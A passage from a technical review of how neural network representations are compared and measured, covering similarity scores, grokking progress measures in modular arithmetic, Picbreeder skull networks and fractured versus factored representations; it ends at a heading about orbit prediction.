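Linear regression makes models look much more similar to the brain than decision variable correlation does. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on recordings from the same collection, models predict activity in IT about 90 per cent as well as one animal's activity predicts another's. By decision variable correlation, models agree with monkeys only about half as well as monkeys agree with each other. A flexible regression can find a match somewhere in a network's many activations even if the network sorts individual images differently.

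Decision variable correlation also avoids a weakness of Cohen's kappa. If two observers' accuracies differ by d, kappa cannot exceed (1 − d)²/(1 + d²), which is 0.45 for a difference of 30 percentage points. Kappa also rises when the observers share a bias. A decision variable has no cut-off, so a bias towards one category doesn't change the correlation, much as it doesn't change AUC.

The negative trend is based on two monkeys and a small sample of their neurons. The monkeys only looked at the pictures and made no decisions, so the study compares decisions that a linear classifier could make from each system's activity.

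### Better performance with less informative hidden states

CKA gives the same score regardless of the order in which two networks are compared, so it cannot show which representation contains more information. For example, the two networks described earlier both report the first of two input numbers. The hidden state that keeps both numbers determines the other network's hidden state, but cannot be recovered from it.

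Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, use a score with a direction. For each input, they find its nearest neighbour among network A's hidden states and look up how near that neighbour ranks in network B. If closeness in A predicts closeness in B, most of these ranks are low. If it predicts nothing, they spread evenly. With the ranks sorted into M equal bins and pᵢ as the share in bin i, the score is

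CCE(A → B) = log M + Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

It is 0 for an even spread and rises as the ranks concentrate in fewer bins.

Umar and Laio trained two networks with 20 hidden neurons on the same noisy data, one linear and one with ReLU. The correct answer was a linear function of 200 inputs, which favoured the linear network, and it made smaller errors on new data at nearly every training-set size. But the ReLU network's hidden states predicted neighbours in the linear network better than the reverse. Umar and Laio conclude that task performance is not enough to judge the quality of a representation, and that symmetric scores such as CKA cannot detect this difference. They did not run CKA, but the point about it follows because CKA gives the same score in both directions.

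Here, "more informative" means more informative about the other network's hidden states, not about the task. In Umar and Laio's theoretical analysis, the linear network's hidden states all lie along a single line, which is enough to produce one output number. A ReLU network that keeps more information about the input will be more informative about such a network than the reverse. The linear network may just have discarded information its output does not need, which is an advantage according to the parameter-noise argument in the previous section.

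The same study also separates performance from similarity between networks. For two linear networks trained on separate samples of n examples with d inputs, where n is larger than d, the correlation between what their hidden layers learn is

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(n/d − 1))

where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise in the training data. With n = 2d, ρ is 0.83 for a ratio of 5 and 0.5 for a ratio of 1, although error on new data is the same in both cases. Equally accurate networks can therefore be more or less alike, depending on the data that trained them.

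### Accuracy and task structure in ConceptARC

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's accuracy with how its hidden states group different tasks, whereas the studies discussed so far compare one system with another. Its 1,600 generated puzzles each require a solver to infer a rule from three pairs of coloured grids and apply it to ten new grids. Each puzzle combines a layout (which objects appear and where), a selector (which objects to change) and an action (how to change them), and illustrates one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count".

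Qwen3.5-27B, the best open-weight model tested, got 63.48 per cent of the test grids right. Its accuracy ranged from 83 per cent on "center" to 33 per cent on "count". It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent.

Mondorf and colleagues recorded the model's hidden state at the end of the third example, when it had seen enough to infer the rule. They computed how often a puzzle's hidden state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same label than to that of a puzzle with a different label, where chance is 50 per cent. In early layers, puzzles grouped mainly by layout. Grouping by action rose from 61.6 per cent at layer 0 to 73.4 per cent at layer 39. At layer 39, the figures for concept, layout and selector were 64.5, 62.5 and 57.7 per cent.

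The hidden states reflect more than the puzzles' measured visual features, although puzzles with the same action might look alike. Grouping the puzzles directly by those features gave 59.96 per cent, while the peak fell only to 71.6 per cent when the comparison was limited to puzzles with the same type of layout and very similar grids.

Stronger grouping did not go with higher accuracy. VARC, a small network trained from scratch on the puzzles, got only 17.59 per cent of the grids right, but its representations grouped puzzles by action 86.2 per cent of the time. VARC and Qwen are not strictly comparable, because VARC's grouping figure is for a vector that it learns for each puzzle during training, whereas Qwen's is for hidden states computed from the examples. Within Qwen, too, grouping by selector was weak, yet accuracy was 66 per cent on concepts that depend mainly on choosing the right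 objects, against 61 per cent on concepts that depend mainly on the action. Mondorf and colleagues describe the link between grouping and behaviour as correlational and suggest shifting a puzzle's hidden state towards another cluster to see whether the answer changes.

### Behaviour as a yardstick

Behaviour may seem the wrong standard for judging these scores. Researchers look inside networks because outputs do not reveal everything, and a score that always agreed with behaviour would add nothing to it. Judged by behaviour, a score that correctly registers the difference between the identity network and the sheared one would rank below a score that misses it.

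Bo and colleagues accept part of this objection. They hold that a similarity score should not be high when behaviour differs greatly, but they do not require similar behaviour to imply similar representations. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give this one-way requirement a theoretical basis. They prove that if two representations can each be reconstructed from the other, they are equally useful for any task that depends only on the input. The converse is false because two representations can share the information needed for a task and differ in everything else.

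They checked this on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision networks. For each pair, they trained a simple map from one network's hidden states to the other's and fed the result into the second network's remaining layers. As representational similarity approached 1, the second network became almost certain to keep more than 95 per cent of its accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity also met this threshold. Even the one-way rule that high similarity predicts preserved accuracy concerns only what a suitable readout could do with the hidden states, as the network with the swapped readout shows.

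A correlation coefficient is a poor test of a one-way rule because both kinds of mismatch lower it. Procrustes distance's correlation of 0.70 could reflect pairs of models that behave alike but differ internally, which would not be a fault in the score, or pairs that the score rates as internally similar but that behave differently, which would be a serious fault. Counting only the second kind of mismatch would be a fairer test.

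Comparing behaviour directly instead of using similarity scores would not solve the problem either. Ding and colleagues point out that a small set of tests can miss important differences between representations, and that similarity scores can help identify behaviours worth testing. For example, the scores detected differences between their BERT copies that did not show up on ordinary sentences.

Researchers can also judge similarity scores by how the networks were trained. Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of models on correct or random labels, or on data with or without a shortcut that revealed the answer, then checked whether models from the same group came out as more similar under each score. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 1.00 at separating the shortcut groups for an image classifier but only 0.38 for BERT. This test does not depend on the models' outputs, but it assumes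 that models with the same training work in the same way, and Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully control what a model learns.

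## Modular arithmetic: internal structure that grows while accuracy stands still

A network can reach the same training accuracy by memorising examples or by learning the rule behind them, and in some small tasks it memorises early and learns the rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96, and 96 + 1 is 0. One network saw half of the table for division modulo 97 and had to fill in the other half. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it had almost no success before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get the answers right. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking.

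Training and test accuracy both change little during the long wait before the network generalises, so neither shows whether anything is changing inside it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that learned to add modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted the training pairs early and generalised after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Nanda and colleagues used the finished weights to work out the algorithm it had learned, then looked for traces of that algorithm in earlier versions of the network.

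### Addition as rotation

The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. These two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn leads back to the start just as 113 leads back to 0. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs with the usual trigonometric identities:

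cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output layer then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, w is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The cosine and sine are −0.223 and −0.975 for 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for 4. The identities give

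cos(w(5 + 4)) = (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) ≈ −0.22

sin(w(5 + 4)) = (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) ≈ 0.98

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is the angle for 2. The candidate answers then score as follows:

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 1 and k = 2 added | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

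The second frequency widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With a modulus of 113, any single frequency gives a lead of only about 0.0015, but the closest wrong answers are different for each frequency, so a few frequencies together give the right answer a clear lead. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call the key frequencies.

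### Restricted and excluded loss

A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores, but this shows only that the scores resemble the algorithm's. Ablations give stronger evidence. If the network uses the algorithm, ten directions in the MLP's activations should be important, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each key frequency. The trained network's loss, which is lower when it gives the right answer a higher probability, was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

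Nanda and colleagues turned such ablations into two measures they could compute at any point in training. They treated each output score as a pattern over the 113 × 113 grid of inputs and decomposed that pattern into waves.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the scores keep only their constant part and the waves cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the scores lose the key frequencies and keep everything else.

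A network that has only memorised should have a high restricted loss and a low excluded loss, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies. A network that relies on the algorithm should show the opposite.

Both measures edit the output scores, which are a linear function of the last hidden state. Removing a wave from the scores therefore has exactly the same effect as removing it from every number in that hidden state and running the output layer as usual. This makes the measures ablations, which test whether the network uses a frequency and not just whether the frequency can be decoded. Use and decodability differ even in this small network, whose embedding (the first layer's encoding of the numbers) contained a sixth frequency that later layers hardly used.

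| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network relied more and more on the algorithm while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped only in the cleanup phase, when the network lost its memorised solution. Until then, the memorised solution apparently outweighed the algorithm's answers on new pairs, so the hidden states held a partial solution that did not show in the output.

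Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, because the algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regulariser. However, Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, so weight decay cannot fully explain grokking.

### Hindsight

Few gap measures are this well supported. Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm down to individual neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency, and replacing their activations with that formula raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Ablations then confirmed that the output depends on the parts it should if the network uses that algorithm.

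The main limitation of these measures is that they require knowing the mechanism the network ends up with. Restricted loss needs a list of key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network, so nobody could have computed it during the original run. Barez and colleagues note that this is typical of progress measures, which researchers derive from the mechanism at the end of training and then apply to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues add that the analysis took a lot of manual work, that the measures apply only to small networks on one task, and that they do not predict when the jump will come.

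Restricted loss can fail to give early warning even when the rule is known in advance. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to judge whether two numbers have the same parity. The rule forms a fixed checkerboard over the grid of inputs, so they could separate it directly from the rest of the output. In the four runs they checked, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before ordinary test loss, after a plateau of thousands of epochs.

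Lin and Wang did find an earlier change by interfering with training. They raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the adjustment had no consistent effect. Later, larger increases brought generalisation forward by more, and larger decreases delayed it by more. This pattern was present roughly 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90 per cent test accuracy. The method takes a lot of compute, with 3,310 retrained copies for one example run. Because each copy must train until it generalises, the method can reveal hidden change after the fact but cannot forecast the jump in accuracy.

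### Measures that need less knowledge of the algorithm

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, use a measure that requires the rule but not the frequencies. Since the right answer depends only on a + b, they average each neuron's activity over all pairs with the same sum and calculate

A = (variation that remains after averaging) / (total variation)

where A would be 1 if every neuron responded only to the sum. They also fit a new linear readout to the hidden states, which works as a probe for the answer. It uses only the network's own training pairs, so it has no labels that the network lacked.

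They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8 per cent. Over the same period, A rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 and accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to more than 90 per cent. The new readout reached 90 per cent by update 6,500 in every run, but the networks needed 9,631 to 11,665 updates. So for at least 3,000 updates, a linear readout could get correct answers from the hidden states that the network's output layer did not give.

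That order was reversed in all 30 of their transformer runs, where the new readout reached 50 per cent accuracy later than the network did, by a median of 500 to 1,200 updates depending on the setting. A probe trained on few examples can miss structure that the network already uses, so a low probe score during a plateau is weak evidence that no structure is forming.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) drop the rule as well and use only the labels. They group hidden states by correct answer and randomly project them onto fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear classifier can still separate the groups at least half the time. A lower value means the groups are easier to tell apart. In modular addition, in combining permutations and in a parity task, about 20 to 80 per cent of the total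 fall in critical dimension on training inputs came before test accuracy began to rise. On test inputs the share was only 5 to 50 per cent, so in some settings most of the change on new examples came during or after that rise.

The measure does not depend on how a network solves a task, so it works across tasks but, unlike restricted loss, cannot identify an algorithm. It can still show when a late rise in accuracy does not reflect hidden progress. Chou and colleagues re-examined a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits, in which the networks started with enlarged weights and trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. The representation got worse during the plateau before test accuracy rose, as shown by an increase in critical dimension and a drop in the accuracy of a linear probe.

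### Intrinsic dimension as a general indicator

Intrinsic dimension needs neither the rule nor the labels. It is the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally. A curled sheet of paper, for instance, has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even though it sits in three-dimensional space. A common estimator, TwoNN, uses each point's distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points spread evenly over d dimensions, then

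share of points with r₂/r₁ greater than x = x⁻ᵈ

The ratio therefore exceeds 2 for half the points on a line, a quarter of the points on a surface, and one in 32 points in five dimensions. A researcher can use the observed ratios to solve for the dimension, d.

*Less is More* (2025) applies the estimator to the last-layer hidden states of small transformers that learn to add modulo 197. The dimension rose in the first few thousand steps of every run. It then dropped markedly in the runs that went on to generalise, which were those trained on more than 20 per cent of the addition table. The drop distinguishes between runs with equally perfect training accuracy, and measuring it requires only training inputs. But it began at about the same time as the rise in validation accuracy, so the measure detects generalisation but gives little advance notice of it.

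Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, found the same pattern in a similar transformer. Its intrinsic dimension rose to 20–25 during memorisation and fell to about 5 at grokking. The prominence of the largest loop in the embedding also increased, from about 0.08 to between 0.20 and 0.25. In the known algorithm, each key frequency places the numbers on a circle, so a loop is expected, whereas a low dimension is compatible with many other solutions. As a control, Tang and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels. Networks still grokked with up to 10 per cent shuffled, but at 20 per cent or more they failed to generalise within 60,000 steps and the loop signal did not appear. The loop measure was much less clear on handwritten digits, which have no such cyclic structure.

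Results also depend on when the network is measured. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked effective rank, a related quantity that estimates how many directions the embedding's weights spread over. In simple feed-forward networks, the rank at grokking was three to five times its final value, and it kept falling for at least 10,000 steps. Two networks with slightly different limits on the size of their weights looked similar at grokking, with ranks of about 46 and 48, but ended at about 42 and 12. The delay also depends on the architecture. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state, to a transformer reduced the share of the compression complete by grokking from 87 to 25 per cent.

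These timings need not conflict, because effective rank was measured on the embedding weights and intrinsic dimension on hidden states. Correlated timing also cannot show that compression helps a network generalise. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) therefore intervenes on dimension directly, penalising variation outside a chosen set of directions during training, and reports that changes in dimension consistently come before generalisation. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, made grokking more than ten times faster with a different penalty, one that favours regular representations. These experiments show that penalties on the representation can change when a network generalises. But a penalty applied throughout training changes the weights in many ways at once, so it isolates the effect of dimension less cleanly than removing a frequency isolates the effect of that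 frequency.

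## Two networks that draw the same picture

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that output the same picture of a skull. One evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations, and the other learned by gradient descent to copy that picture. Their hidden layers can be inspected by eye, without the algebra that the linear and modular networks required, and the hidden neurons look very different in the two networks. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models, including language models, may also perform well despite badly organised representations.

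### Neurons as images

Each network draws one picture, pixel by pixel. Its inputs are the pixel's x and y coordinates, which run from −1 to 1, the pixel's distance from the centre, and a constant. Its three outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every point of a 256 × 256 grid produces the whole picture. Each hidden neuron also gives one number per pixel, so its activity across the grid can also be shown as a picture. These pictures show the network's hidden states for every input on the grid, whereas showing a language model's hidden states for every possible input would be impossible.

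Picbreeder showed a visitor 15 pictures at a time. The visitor chose one or more as parents, and the site mutated their networks to make the next generation. A mutation could change a weight or add a neuron or connection, so the networks started small and grew. Neurons could apply various functions, including sine and a bell-shaped curve, 2e^(−z²) − 1. The bell curve gives 0.56 for both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so a later neuron that receives x only through this curve produces a pattern whose left and right halves match.

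Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to minimise the squared error over all the pixels. Gradient descent reproduced the skull almost perfectly, though it had failed in all three attempts on the original, irregular wiring.

### Fractured and unified representations

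A representation is fractured if it stores information about one concept in disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. It is entangled if things that should vary independently affect one another, for instance if changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the trees behind. The opposite ideal is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once, reuses it wherever it applies and keeps independent features separate. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed objective, typically by gradient descent, tends to produce fractured, entangled representations.

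Suppose a network must output |x|, the distance from the picture's vertical midline. It could do so in either of two ways:

unified: y = w|x|

fractured: y = w₁ReLU(x) + w₂ReLU(−x)

With all the weights at 1, the outputs are the same for every x. The difference appears when a weight changes.

| | Output at x = 0.4 | Output at x = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Either network, all weights 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unified network, w = 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
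| Fractured network, w₁ = 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The unified network has a single weight for both sides, so its output stays symmetrical. The fractured network computes each side separately, so changing one side doesn't affect the other.

### Neuron images and weight sweeps

In the evolved skull network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers and persist to the output. Different neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network's neurons show irregular, fine-grained patterns whose left and right halves do not match until the output layer, after twelve layers.

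A weight sweep varies one weight while holding the others fixed, and redraws the picture at each value. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, sweeps distort the skull and nearly always break its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the fruit, whereas a weight that resizes the trained apple also alters its stem. The published figures show sweeps chosen to present both kinds of network at their best, but the full set is online.

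Networks with only ReLU neurons had the disorder too, so unusual activation functions do not explain it. Some neurons in the ReLU skull network show a recognisable skull overlaid with fine patterns that later layers cancel out.

The disorder might instead come from looking at neurons one at a time. In the fractured example above, the sum of the two neurons' activities is |x| and their difference is x. Apart from scale, a 45-degree rotation therefore turns the pair into one symmetrical neuron and one that passes x along. To test whether a rotation would remove the disorder in the trained skull network, Kumar and colleagues redrew its layers along their principal components. The patterns looked slightly more orderly but nothing like those in the evolved network. They also swept groups of weights in random directions, which is equivalent to sweeping one weight after a random rotation. The evolved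 skull stayed symmetrical during these sweeps, but the trained one did not.

The random sweeps show that the trained picture is more fragile, but they are weak evidence that no orderly basis exists. In the example, the output stays symmetrical only if w₁ and w₂ change by the same amount, which almost never happens along a random direction. A random sweep would therefore suggest that the fractured pair has no orderly basis, even though a simple rotation reveals a symmetrical neuron.

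### Why the difference might matter

Kumar and colleagues argue that fracture and entanglement could harm three abilities:

- **Generalisation.** Where training data are sparse, a network has to apply principles that it learned elsewhere. If it encodes a principle in several narrow pieces, none of them may apply to the new case.
- **Creativity.** Inventing a new face means changing some features while preserving others. The weight sweeps suggest that the evolved network can produce such variations and the trained one cannot.
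- **Continual learning.** Learning changes the weights, so it is easier if small changes preserve what the network already does well. If separate parts of a network do arithmetic for calculus and for physics, a better method learned in one would not carry over to the other.

The skull experiment is mainly relevant to the second and third arguments, because it tests what happens when weights change. It does not test generalisation, since the trained network saw every pixel on the grid. As in the linear case, networks with identical outputs generalise equally well. The representation could still affect generalisation indirectly, by influencing which function a network learns from incomplete data.

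The sweeps also favour the evolved network, because its ancestors underwent similar changes. Picbreeder mutated weights and wiring, and a lineage continued only if people liked some of the mutated pictures, so breeding selected for networks that change in appealing ways. The trained network only had to match the pixels of a single skull, which don't show that the mouth should be able to move without the eyes. In linear networks, random noise in the weights favours representations that reflect the task, and mutation may have had a similar effect here.

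Kumar and colleagues largely accept that history is the likely explanation. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between iterations 20 and 36, well before anything resembling a skull, and later generations built on it. They also cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, in which the same evolutionary algorithm was given Picbreeder images as fixed targets. It produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. But the two skull networks differ in several ways, including human selection, gradual growth and the number of connections, so comparing them cannot show which difference produced the order.

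The evidence from language models is behavioural. In three out of three trials, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten. A later model, GPT-4o, could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but not the words at given positions in a sentence. These failures could come from separate mechanisms for the same operation, or from a single mechanism that receives better input in one case than in the other. GPT-4 got the animals right, and Kumar and colleagues reply that broader training may have hidden the fracture without removing it. The skull example shows that this is possible, but if failures count as signs of fracture and successes don't count against it, only a measurement inside the network can test the hypothesis.

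### Training for regular activations

In 2026, Sheppard and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the original hypothesis, introduced a way to encourage regular representations during gradient descent. Their unified factored organiser, or UFO, is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The input is the main network's internal activity. The main network minimises

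L = L_task + λL_rec

where L_rec is the autoencoder's mean squared reconstruction error and λ rises from zero early in training. Before compression, the method rescales each neuron's activity to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the main network cannot reduce the penalty simply by shrinking its activations. The autoencoder itself learns only from the activations that it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might learn to accommodate the irregular ones, and the pressure to change them would weaken.

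For the Picbreeder butterfly, one version compressed each neuron's 65,536-pixel image into two numbers, and another compressed a layer's activity at one pixel into four numbers. In the successful runs, the neurons were more often symmetrical and showed parts of the butterfly more clearly than those of an ordinary trained network. Other runs reproduced the butterfly badly because of an unlucky random start or poorly chosen settings. Even the successful networks drew its small body less accurately.

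Neurons can be more compressible without forming a unified representation. The version that compressed single neurons produced many near-copies of the same pattern. These are easy to compress but redundant, and redundancy is one of the faults that the hypothesis attributes to fracture. Sheppard and colleagues judged the butterfly networks from their neuron images and did not report weight sweeps, so it is unclear whether they vary as gracefully as the evolved networks.

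The numerical evidence comes from grokking, or delayed generalisation. Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97 and recorded how many steps it took to reach 99 per cent accuracy on the other half. The median over eight runs was 98,000 steps with weight decay alone. The table gives the medians with weight decay and an autoencoder.

| What the autoencoder compresses | Learns only from its best reconstructions | Learns from all activity | Random weights, never trained |
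|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron's activity across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | No median; 1 of 8 runs generalised |
| A layer's neuron activity on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |

The fastest version reached 99 per cent about 12 times sooner than weight decay alone. Without weight decay, it cut the median from 1.255 million steps to 11,000, although two of its eight runs failed to generalise within the four-million-step limit.

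These results support the limited claim that pressure towards compressible activity can help a network find a regular solution when the task has one. Division modulo 97 follows a single exact rule, and even without an autoencoder, the network's activity is highly regular by the time it has generalised. It is less clear that the benefit comes from what the autoencoder learns about regularity, because autoencoders with fixed random weights still made generalisation two to three times faster when they compressed whole layers. This may be because any narrow bottleneck discourages separate solutions for separate problems. Selective learning helped further in every case.

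The link to Picbreeder is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Picbreeder's orderly neuron images inspired the method, but the version that directly regularises each neuron's activity across inputs gave the smallest gain among the selective versions, about twofold. Without weight decay, only one of its eight runs generalised. The largest gains came from regularising attention weights, which the picture networks do not have. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the autoencoder settings by trial and error but compared them with only one strength of weight decay. They measured learning speed in training steps, which leaves out the autoencoder's extra computation. Both kinds of network eventually reached 99 per cent accuracy, so the experiment shows faster learning but does not show that the more regular of two equally accurate networks works better afterwards.

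### Putting a number on disorder

Judging neuron images by eye does not scale to large networks, and Sheppard and colleagues call for better measures of fracture. They cite a 2026 thesis by Kevin Xu that applies total variation, a measure from image analysis, to networks that draw pictures. For a neuron with activity a(p) at pixel p, one common form is

TV = Σ |a(p) − a(q)|

where the sum covers all pairs of neighbouring pixels p and q. Smooth images score low and images full of fine patterns score high, so the measure should register the patchwork in the trained skull network.

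But total variation does not directly measure fracture. Along one row of pixels from x = −1 to x = 1, the symmetrical neuron |x| falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1, for a total variation of 2. The one-sided neuron ReLU(x) stays at 0 and then rises to 1, for a total variation of 1. Both neurons range from 0 to 1, yet by this measure the fractured network's neurons are more orderly than the unified network's.

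The averaging measure from the research on modular addition comes closer. For a symmetrical picture, a researcher could average each neuron's activity over pairs of mirror-image pixels and calculate how much variation remains. If x is spread evenly from −1 to 1, all the variation remains in the unified example and only a fifth remains in the fractured one. Rotating the hidden states does not change these figures, so the researcher does not have to choose a basis. But the researcher has to know which regularity to look for, and the measure cannot detect entanglement between, say, an apple's size and its stem.

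Disentanglement scores measure entanglement by comparing a network's neurons with known factors behind the data, such as the size and colour of an object. They do not apply directly to a network that draws one skull, because its inputs differ only in pixel position, and factors such as the width of the mouth are the same for all of them. Those factors would vary if a network drew many skulls. Kumar and colleagues suggest training such networks to see whether more examples lead to a more unified representation.

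The scores also have problems. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the scores on artificial representations built from formulas, so they knew what each score should have been.

| Score | What it measures | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| MCC (mean correlation coefficient) | Pairs each factor with one neuron and averages the strengths of their correlations | Gives 0.83 for pure noise when there are half as many neurons as samples |
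| DCI-D | Whether each neuron matters for predicting only one factor | Rises from about 0.42 to 0.80 for neurons that mix the factors, as neurons per factor increase from 1.5 to 10 |
| R² | How much of the factors' variation a probe can predict from the neurons | With a linear probe, cannot distinguish separate factors from linear mixtures of them |

MCC can be high for noise because it is computed from the best match between factors and neurons. With many neurons and few samples, some neurons will correlate with a factor by chance. The expected score for noise scales roughly as √(2 log m / n), where m is the number of neurons and n the number of samples, so collecting more samples lowers it.

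Correlated factors cause a different error, which more samples do not fix. Suppose one neuron computes 2 × size + colour and another computes size + 2 × colour. If size and colour are uncorrelated and vary equally, MCC is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, MCC rises to 0.99, although the neurons mix the factors the same way. MCC can also fail to detect that a network has lost information. It gave a perfect score to a representation that kept one factor and dropped all the others, because it scores only the factors it can pair with a neuron.

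These conditions are common in real networks, which often have far more neurons than a researcher has factors to test. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random representation next to the network's own, much like the baselines for probes. They did not test trained networks, so it is uncertain how often the scores mislead in practice. No single score in their study could confirm that a representation is unified and factored.

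### Transformers that separate independent factors

The most direct evidence against the hypothesis comes from Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained small transformers to predict sequences that five hidden processes generated together. At each step, every process emitted a symbol, and the transformer received only one token that stood for the combination of all five. There were 432 possible tokens, and nothing in a token's label indicated that it combined separate symbols.

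To predict well, the transformer has to keep track of what the sequence implies about each process. Two numbers are enough for each process, so tracking the five processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. Tracking all combinations of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242, of which 135 would account for 95 per cent of the variation. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the transformer's hidden states, close to the prediction for separate tracking. When Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time, the five resulting sets of hidden states also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces.

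The main transformer's hidden states had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint alternative, but a version with 480 gave similar results. The preference for separate tracking also appeared when it made predictions worse. In some runs, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, which creates dependencies that separate tracking cannot capture. The transformers still compressed their hidden states to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. With more noise, the hidden states later expanded into more dimensions, and the transformers recovered some of the lost accuracy.

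Shai and colleagues describe their findings as a reason for representational optimism, the view that Kumar and colleagues criticise. The findings show at least that gradient descent towards a fixed objective can produce factored representations without a special penalty or an evolutionary history. But the two studies use different standards. Shai and colleagues look for separate subspaces, which may run diagonally across many neurons, so a representation they count as factored could look disordered when examined one neuron at a time. They also test separation more than reuse. Three of the five processes were of the same kind, but finding separate subspaces does not show whether the transformer has one mechanism for all three or a separate version for each.

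The training data differ even more. The sequences contained many combinations of five processes, so the transformer could learn from the data which parts vary independently. The skull network was trained on one picture, whose parts never varied. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that plentiful data might produce unified representations, and they expect the most fracture where examples are scarce. Training the same transformers on sequences that leave out most combinations of the five processes would test that prediction directly.

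## A model that predicts planetary orbits without recovering the law of gravity

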